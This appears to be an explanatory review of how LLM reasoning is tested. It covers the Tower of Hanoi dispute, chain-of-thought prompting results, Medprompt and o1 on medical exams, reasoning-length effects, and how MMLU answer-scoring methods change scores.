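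The code in Webb and colleagues' experiment handled only the lookup. The model still had to notice what had changed and apply the same change elsewhere, so the code was a fair aid. But once the letters are numbered, the task is to see how 1 2 3 4 changes to 1 2 3 5 and do the same to 9 10 11 12, which is as familiar as the ordinary alphabet. The code therefore also removed the unfamiliarity that the critics had deliberately introduced. GPT-4 still deserves some credit, because it found this translation without instructions, and letter-string puzzles were designed partly to test the ability to find a new way to describe a problem.

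In a later experiment, a model often followed the rule but failed the lookup within a single answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on three-letter strings. With two worked examples, they solved most problems where the last letter moves forward, but did worse when the first letter moves back, as in *bcd* to *acd*. On these, Google's Gemma always got the unchanged last letter right, but got the changed first letter right in only 23.6 per cent of cases. It evidently copied what should stay the same but could not reliably produce the preceding letter.

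### From 1,023 moves to 32,767

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They chose puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

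Let M(n) be the smallest number of moves for n disks. The largest disk can move only when the other n − 1 are stacked on the spare peg, which takes M(n − 1) moves. Moving the largest disk takes one more, and putting the others back on top of it takes M(n − 1) again. So

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

Adding 1 to both sides gives M(n) + 1 = 2 × (M(n − 1) + 1). So M(n) + 1 is 2 for one disk and doubles with every extra disk. It therefore equals 2ⁿ, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

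The models had to write each move as three numbers, so that [1, 0, 2] means "move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a critique of the study, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write at most 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
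| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The team collected 25 answers per model and puzzle size, and software checked every move. Solutions longer than necessary counted as correct, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. Performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

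### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test confused reasoning with writing out the moves. No model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 15 disks. The list for ten disks would fit, but the prompt also told models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution, and the limit leaves room for only six such lists. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long".

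Lawsen asked models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, so that they didn't have to write out the long list of moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

Asking for a program spares the model much more than writing out the moves, because the computer that runs the program also keeps track of the disks and carries out every step. The model only has to state the method, which it may have memorised, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. In the letter puzzles, code only looked up positions, but here it solves the entire puzzle. The result shows that a model can produce a correct method for 15 disks, but it gives no evidence that the model could follow that method for hundreds of moves.

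Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point in a revised version of their paper. They compare the models to a student who complains about integrating by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a student who wrote the integration software would have shown a good deal of understanding. It would work better if the student had only memorized the program.

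### Errors long before the limit

The output limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes up 4 per cent of the limit. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit but argues that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the answers contain wrong moves long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically comes within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped towers of more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

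Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, used a panel of language models to identify failed attempts in which the model wrote that the task was too long for it. These made up 73 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, so Lawsen was right that these models often gave up. The figure for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 11 per cent.

A model that stops early might still have failed if it had continued. The same team trained a small open model on solutions that contained no such remarks. On seven-disk problems, the rate of these remarks fell from 63 to 34 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent (from one problem in 30 to two), so giving up accounted for very few of the failures at that size.

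### When the method is in the prompt

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected an improvement, since finding a method should take much more work than following one.

If the models had already learned the method, as Lawsen's test suggests, supplying it would make no difference. The Apple team anticipated this and repeated the experiment with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of counters swap places, but again found no improvement. However, the Checkers Jumping method they supplied tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi result is therefore clearer, because supplying that puzzle's method removes the planning and leaves only the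 execution, which still fails.

Occasional slips may be enough to explain that failure. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the others, its first error comes after about 100 moves on average, however long the full solution is. An error at move 100 of 1,023 rules out the output limit as the cause, but slips at this rate would produce such an error.

Independent slips do not fit the results exactly, because a model with a 1 per cent error rate would fail on more than a quarter of five-disk towers. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that small inaccuracies build up as the text gets longer and cause an error once they cross a threshold. Their formula depends on the number of steps c, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. For q = 2 it reduces to

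accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

The table compares the two accounts, using an invented noise rate of 0.0001.

| Moves | Independent 1% slips | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 73% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 1,023 | 0.003% | 1% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy is almost perfect for short lists and then drops steeply as lists get longer, even though the noise rate stays the same. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly without reasoning breaking down at a particular size.

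Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on a tower of ten disks with shuffled labels, so the models could not recite a memorised solution. The prompt stated which disk to move at each step. (The position of the last 1 in the move's binary number determines the disk. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.) The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still fell as the list grew, following the predicted curve.

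A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines, so the fit alone is modest evidence. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the researchers prescribed a method. But the fit and the supplied rule together make it unlikely that the models failed because they could not find the solution. The experiments show that the models fail to carry out a known rule without mistakes. They cannot settle whether this is a failure of reasoning, because that depends on what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include exact execution, while Lawsen treats it as mechanical work.

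### River crossings that nobody can solve

Lawsen also objected that the Apple team had mistakenly included river-crossing puzzles with no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the team gave the models such cases and scored them zero for not solving them.

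In the revised version, the team kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They note that most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 crossings. Those early failures therefore remain after the correction removes the invalid puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

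The large puzzle is easier because its boat can carry two pairs at once. One pair can then bring the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 trips. The result shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could write out nearly 200 correct steps when they followed a simple pattern, but it is little evidence about planning, because enlarging the boat had removed the conflict that made the puzzle hard. Shojaee and colleagues gave much the same reason for leaving such cases out.

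### One move at a time

If long answers cause the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, shorter ones should help, but models in two studies still failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. It still failed at about eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let models move one disk at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on smaller towers than before and often got stuck in loops. The team ran each test only once, and every request included the full history of moves, so the input still grew.

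Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They split the task into single moves, made several separate model calls for each, and chose the move by vote. If errors are independent and each call is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a majority of nine calls is wrong about once in 80 million steps.

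In this setup, a model does not have to stay accurate over a long text, which is a large part of what the Apple team wanted to test. The surrounding software stores the position, counts the votes and starts the next step. The result shows that a system built from language models can carry out a very long procedure, but not that a model can do so in one answer.

Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and had them carry it out one step at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare at every step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were easy, but at a few positions the models were wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the error. With 15 counters on each side, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never finished the puzzle by voting on single moves. It succeeded in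 every run when it also worked out the next eight moves wherever the votes disagreed, because a wrong move often leads to a visible contradiction later. Voting alone therefore failed partly because the task was cut into pieces that were too small.

### Where models stand

The Tower of Hanoi has not been a serious obstacle since 2025 when models are allowed to write and run code. The number of disks they can manage in a single written answer has been rising, but unevenly. In *BeyondBench* (2025), most open models handled three to five disks and failed completely at six or more. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not collapse at its fourth difficulty level. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level, and no model solved the fifth.

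GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all date from late 2025, so their results are best read as a minimum for what the strongest models can do a year later. The evidence on shuffled alphabets is older, since the comparisons with people used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024 or before. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models to future work.

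## Step-by-step prompts: from large gains to built-in reasoning

The prompts in Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles allowed the models to write only an answer. Many tests before 2022 worked the same way, and even the largest models did badly on problems with several steps. That year, researchers got much higher scores from the same models by having them write out intermediate steps first. Newer reasoning models do this by default, so the choice of prompt now makes less difference.

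### One word problem, answered two ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced its method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered that 27 apples were left when the example in the prompt gave only a final answer. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

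A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, that computation must cover both the subtraction and the addition. If it writes out the steps, the "3" becomes part of its input, and it only has to add 6. Longer problems take more steps and so get more computation.

A model can also make a mistake at any step, as happened in the long answers to the Tower of Hanoi. Writing out the steps therefore helps only when the model is more likely to make a mistake by answering immediately than by working through them.

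Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gain on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. It solved 6.5 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without steps and 14.3 per cent with them. When it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, it solved 6.4 per cent, so the extra tokens alone did not help. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it solved 6.1 per cent, so the examples had not helped merely by prompting it to recall relevant knowledge.

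### Eight examples and a different verdict

The main experiment put eight solved problems before each test question. The comparison prompt used solved problems without the steps, so it also showed the model what kind of answer to give. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that three sizes of PaLM, another Google model, solved:

| Parameters | Examples without steps | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|
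| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Without steps in the prompt, a model nearly 70 times larger scored only 13 points higher, which suggested that size did little for mathematical reasoning. Adding steps tripled the largest model's score, which narrowly beat the previous best of 55 per cent, set by a specially trained version of GPT-3 with a second model to check its answers.

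Step-by-step prompts did not help small models, and sometimes made them worse, because these models wrote fluent but illogical steps. The prompts did not help with easy problems either. The largest PaLM model scored 94.1 per cent on single-operation problems with or without them, but on MultiArith, a set of problems that take several operations, its score rose from 42.2 to 94.7 per cent.

Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The same is true of their own prompts. In a pilot test, two of the researchers failed to write examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote an example with which the model solved the task perfectly.

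### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Once the model had written its reasoning, they used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table gives text-davinci-002's scores in per cent.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
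| Eight examples without steps | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

One sentence with no mathematics thus helped far more than eight solved problems that showed no steps. The team compared 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5 per cent and "Let's think" scored 57.5. "Abrakadabra!" and a remark about a good restaurant did no better than the bare question, so adding text alone did not produce the gain. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) then used software to search for better wording and found a longer sentence that raised the score from 78.7 to 82.0.

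Some of the reported gains did not come from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. But a model that guessed "yes" or "no" would score about 50, so a score of 12.7 means that most replies were in a form the scoring program could not use. When Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with the words "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 per cent without steps and 52.3 with them, so the gain disappeared. On MultiArith, the same change made little difference (22.7 per cent without steps and 79.3 with them), so the format of the replies does not explain that gain.

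### The tasks on which models had trailed people

BIG-Bench is a collection of over 200 language tasks, many with scores from human raters. Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues picked out the tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average rater. They removed those with too few examples or awkward scoring, and the remaining 23 became a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. They then retested models on it, with three worked examples per task.

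The steps raised average scores, most of all for Codex, an OpenAI model trained on a lot of computer code. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) replotted the results and found that Codex's high average came from algorithmic tasks, such as working out whether "not (not True)" is true or false. On tasks closer to ordinary language, Codex gained little or got worse. Suzgun's team had also chosen tasks on which models did badly when they answered directly. This favoured large gains, because the set was likely to include many tasks for which direct answering was the main obstacle.

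Schaeffer and colleagues also rewrote the worked examples so that the reasoning made no sense but still ended in the right answer. In one example, tomorrow being 11/12/2019 meant that today was 11/12/2018. Codex did nearly as well on average with these examples as with valid ones, and better than with no steps at all. At least three of the original prompts already contained mistakes, including −61 × −3 = 123. The researchers could afford to test only one model, but the result suggests that Codex learned from the examples to write out steps but not to reason correctly.

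### Mathematics gains, most other subjects don't

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that written reasoning helped mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. Many researchers believed by then that it helped with almost any difficult question. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 per cent with written reasoning and 56.1 without it.

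The team then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, as much as 95 per cent of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's answer.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For a word problem, the model first wrote a short program as its plan. It then answered directly from the plan, worked through the plan in writing, or had a computer run it. For many models and datasets, having a plan explained only a small part of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running it on a computer usually helped most. A question about where on a river you could fill an upright cup involves no such calculation, so written steps can improve little.

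These limits still hold for models without built-in reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three such models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Step-by-step prompts added 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks, but 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and a school science test. Kurtulush warns that the models may have memorised some of the science answers, which would also leave the steps nothing to improve on those questions.

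### When written steps lower the score

Steps can also lead a model away from the expected answer. One question in Kojima and colleagues' tests asked where someone would probably find a well-used toy car. Without steps, text-davinci-002 correctly chose "child's room", but with steps it reasoned that a child's room is usually in a house and chose "house". Its reasoning is sound, but the question asks for the most natural answer, not one that follows from a chain of true statements. On the benchmark that included this question, the model's overall accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent when it used steps.

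Social judgments can suffer in the same way. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of robots' behaviour with people's ratings. In one experiment, the correlation between them fell by 0.15 when GPT-4 had to give reasons first.

A reasoning prompt can lower a model's score just by spoiling the format of its answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning and required answers in JSON, with a tight limit on length. At the hardest level, a reasoning prompt sharply reduced the share of valid JSON for 11 of 13 models because their reasoning used up the space. For Mistral-7B, the share fell from 70.4 to 7.3 per cent. At another level, the same kind of prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2 to 42.7 per cent. A lower score after a reasoning prompt therefore shows bad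 reasoning only if the tester has checked that the model could still deliver its answer.

### Medical examinations before and after o1

The most elaborate prompts came in 2023. MedQA is a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score on it from 81.4 per cent with five fixed examples to 90.2 per cent with a procedure called Medprompt. This beat the 86.5 per cent scored by Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra training on medical questions. Med-PaLM 2's earlier lead had seemed to confirm that a general model could not match a specialist one.

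For each test question, Medprompt finds the five most similar questions in a separate training set and puts them in the prompt with step-by-step explanations. GPT-4 wrote these explanations beforehand, and the software discarded any that led to a wrong answer. The model then answers the question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt selects the most frequent answer. The written reasoning added 3.4 points, more than any other component, although each component's contribution depends on the order in which the researchers added them. In a simpler set-up, GPT-4 scored 86.9 per cent with its own explanations and 83.8 per cent with explanations by medical experts.

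Adjusting a prompt this much can overfit it to the test questions. To check for this, the team set aside a fifth of each of nine medical datasets until the end. The average score was 91.3 per cent on these unseen questions and 90.6 per cent on the rest, so overfitting does not explain the gain.

A year later, much of this work had become unnecessary. OpenAI had trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The follow-up paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), reports that the model scored 96.0 per cent on MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples. It scored 98.2 per cent on a Japanese licensing examination held after its training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

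Not all the techniques that had helped GPT-4 worked on o1-preview. Five worked examples significantly lowered its score on MedQA, and a detailed task description helped only slightly. Voting over several runs still improved every result, and so did telling the model to reason for longer. GPT-4 with Medprompt still scored higher than o1-preview on one test, which covered clinical knowledge, by 95.8 per cent to 93.6.

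The sequel doesn't show how much of the improvement came from built-in reasoning, because o1-preview was a newer model and may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways. GPT-4o, a newer general model without built-in reasoning, scored only 84.4 per cent with a plain prompt. This suggests reasoning accounts for a large part of o1-preview's lead, though comparing two different models is not a controlled experiment.

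### Prompts for models that already reason

Even before o1, models had begun to write out steps without being asked. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), ChatGPT models did so on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers had to tell them not to explain in order to test them without steps, and the models still solved most of the questions. By 2024, chatbots wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems, so Sprague and colleagues also had to instruct models to answer immediately.

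Researchers at the Wharton School tested popular prompting advice in a series of reports. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that being polite or restricting how the model could answer sometimes raised accuracy on a question and sometimes lowered it, with no way to tell in advance. Results also depended heavily on the standard for a pass. For example, a hypothetical model that answers correctly in 70 of 100 attempts passes if a simple majority is enough, but fails if every attempt must be right.

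A later report in the series found that step-by-step prompts had minimal benefit for reasoning models, according to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). The Wharton group also tested another common tip, telling the model that it is an expert, on six models with graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports no consistent gain and some worse results.

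Step-by-step prompts are still a standard way to test new models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) questions this practice because the instructions may now interfere with the reasoning a model would produce on its own.

Even with built-in reasoning, models still differ in ability and fail at some tasks. The best models now get nearly everything right on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement. The best general model averaged 9.8 per cent on it and the best reasoning model 44.8 per cent. These averages are harmonic means, which a very low score on a single task pulls down sharply. The scores are from early 2025, and current models should do better.

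### Did the prompt reveal the ability or supply it?

Researchers often described these gains as the discovery of capabilities the models already had. Kojima and colleagues wrote of knowledge "hidden inside" language models, and the Medprompt team wrote that prompting can "unlock" specialist abilities. Whether this description is right depends on what the prompt contains.

"Let's think step by step" contains no information about apples or arithmetic and doesn't change the model's parameters, so the method for solving the problem must come from the model. The nonsensical examples support the same conclusion, since Codex could hardly have learned valid reasoning from them. In these cases, the prompt revealed an ability that earlier tests had missed.

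Other prompts supplied part of the solution. One task in Wei and colleagues' experiments was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". Worked examples raised PaLM's score from 7.6 to 99.4 per cent, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the examples spelled out the whole procedure and the model only had to repeat it with new letters. PaLM could extend the procedure to some degree, since it solved 63 per cent of four-word names after seeing only two-word examples. Medprompt is a mixed case because GPT-4 wrote the explanations, but the software chose similar questions, threw out explanations that led to wrong answers and counted the votes.

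Even a prompt that supplies no information changes which ability the test measures. A person who can multiply large numbers on paper may be unable to do it in their head. Similarly, PaLM's score of 56.9 per cent reflects what it can do when it writes out its working, while 17.9 per cent is still the better estimate of what it can do without writing it out. Both scores are valid, but the first is the better guide to what a user can get from the model, since any user can ask for steps.

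Training raises the same question. If it only makes a model do by default what a good prompt would have made it do, then the developer is eliciting the capability instead of the tester. There is some evidence for this in the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), which describes experiments in which models learned long, self-correcting reasoning from fairly small sets of examples. Scrambling the order and structure of the examples did much more damage than changing individual details. As with the nonsensical prompts, the models seem to have learned mainly how to lay out their reasoning, and a small set of examples is unlikely to teach much new mathematics.

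That doesn't settle the question for commercial models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers to many problems, which could teach it new skills as well as the habit of writing steps. Comparisons between different models, such as the one in which o1-preview drew the best syntax trees, can't separate the two effects. A fair test would compare the trained model with the version from before this training, using the best prompts anyone could find for the earlier version. Usually only the developer has both versions.

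Developers have also limited what testers can see and change. When Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and did not let users change the temperature.

### How long to let a model think

Testers can often still choose whether a model reasons, set its effort level (many services offer low, medium and high), and put a hard limit on the tokens it may use. These settings can change a result as much as the wording of a prompt once did, and more reasoning does not always give a better result.

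*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. When the prompt contained one example, Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning switched off. For Gemma4-31B, switching reasoning on or off made almost no difference on four tasks that the model had nearly mastered. In *BrainBench* (2026), extra thinking helped on questions about what a speaker means when the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics, because the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

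The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy generally rises with the length of the reasoning, then peaks and falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites one explanation, that errors build up with every step, and a finding that the best length gets shorter as models improve.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes a study in which wrong answers used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones. But models write more on harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the extra length need not have caused the errors. To test whether it did, researchers have to vary the length while keeping the questions the same.

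Results of such experiments vary by task. On medical questions, o1-preview did better when Nori and colleagues told it to think for longer. On theory-of-mind questions, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that a cap on thinking tokens reduced errors. Models had often started from the answer options and tried to justify one of them. This is compatible with de Haan and colleagues' finding that reasoning models handle altered stories more reliably, because moderate reasoning can help even if extensive reasoning does harm.

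Longer reasoning also costs more. Nori and colleagues estimated that answering all the MedQA questions cost about $5 using GPT-4o with examples (88 per cent accuracy), $50 using GPT-4o with Medprompt (92 per cent) and $500 using five votes from o1-preview (96 per cent). Prices have changed since 2024, but a tester with a small budget can still under-elicit a model by buying too little computation. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, the tester should raise the reasoning effort until the score stops improving, and also try a lower setting in case the model has been thinking too long.

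## Grading free-form answers

In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA-65B had two very different scores on MMLU. Meta had reported about 64 per cent, while a public ranking of open models listed about 49. Hugging Face, the company that ran the ranking, traced the gap to the software that scored the answers. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that researchers were using to run the benchmark. One came from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, one (HELM) from Stanford University and one (the Harness) from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. All three use the same questions and put five solved examples before each. They gave these scores, in per cent:

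| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The Harness ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, while the original program and HELM ranked it below both LLaMA models. The scoring rule is a more likely cause than the small differences in the prompts, such as the Harness leaving out an opening line that names the subject. The original program and HELM also used different wording from each other, but they still produced nearly equal scores.

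### Three scoring rules for one question

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the correct option is "A. via protein transporters called GLUT4". The prompt ends with "Answer:".

The original program looks only at the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the highest as the model's choice. HELM has the model write its most probable token from the whole vocabulary and checks whether it is the right letter. The Harness, as it worked in early 2023, computed the probability of each complete option, letter and text together. Here is how one set of invented probabilities would fare:

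| Possible continuation | First token | Rest of the option | Whole option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| "The" | 0.30 | | |

The original program marks this answer right, because A is the most probable letter. HELM marks it wrong, because the model would write "The". The Harness also marks it wrong, because option B as a whole is more probable than option A. As in the grammar tests, length and rare words lower a text's probability, so an option with a word like "GLUT4" is less likely to be chosen. Some programs reduce this bias by averaging over the tokens.

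The weakest models did better under the Harness. Falcon-7B scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing when it had to pick a letter, but 35 per cent when the Harness compared the full text of the options. It may often have favoured the right option without having learned to answer with its letter. The letter is a task demand for a model like that, whereas the full text seems to have been the bigger obstacle for LLaMA-65B.

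Hugging Face considered choosing the method that gave the highest average score, but noted that restricting the choice to four letters might help weak models too much. The Harness's developers later changed their program to match the original. Scores remained hard to compare, and in 2024 Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* introduced a ranking with standardised prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

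### The first token and the finished answer

Reading off the most probable letter causes more trouble with post-trained models, which may begin a reply with "Sure" or decline to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how much this matters. They gave six post-trained models MMLU questions and survey questions about public issues. For each question, they recorded the most probable option letter at the start of the reply and the option that the finished reply chose. These are some of the MMLU results, in per cent:

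| Model | Choices that differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The smallest Llama model's two choices differed on more than half of the questions, yet its two accuracies are only six points apart. Both choices must have been wrong on many questions, or gains on some questions must have offset losses on others. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two methods measure the same thing.

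Telling the models to start their answers with a letter reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for five of the six models but did not remove it. Adding a formatting example ending in "Answer: C" hurt more than it helped. It made C the most probable first letter about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama model, though that model's written answers were spread more evenly.

Grading the written answer does not always raise a score. The smallest Llama model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so it scored zero on that subject when Wang and colleagues graded its text. Zero is the right score for measuring how useful the model's replies are, but it is little evidence of whether the model could judge the scenarios.

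The follow-up study *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token choices when researchers altered the questions. Results from newer models also support reading the whole reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced versions of Google's Gemma 4 to begin their solutions to school mathematics problems with different tokens. The post-trained version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about one in three million, yet it solved nearly the same number of problems with either one. The base version's accuracy fell from 70 to 55 per cent.

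None of this is an argument against measuring string probabilities on minimal pairs, since that doesn't involve asking the model a question. With the first-token method, researchers ask the model a question but record its answer before it has finished responding.

### From exact match to rubrics

Once a researcher decides to grade the written reply, something has to find the answer in it and decide whether it is right. Suppose that a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes, and the model must say when it arrives. The answer key has 12:15. The model replies:

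"It leaves at 9:40 and travels for 2 hours 35 minutes, so it arrives at a quarter past twelve."

An exact-match program compares the reply with the key, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It marks this reply wrong because the two texts differ. Exact match suits one-word answers, and its typical error is rejecting a correct answer because of its form.

A program that extracts answers by pattern searches the reply for text in the expected format, such as the last clock time written in digits. Here it would find 9:40 and mark it wrong. Wang and colleagues tested methods for identifying which option a model chose in its replies to the survey questions. Simple string matching was right for 55 per cent of replies, while a small language model they had trained on 1,000 hand-labelled replies was right for 99 per cent. Training on only 80 labelled replies was enough to reach 96 per cent.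 A pattern can also stop working when a new version of a model formats its answers differently.

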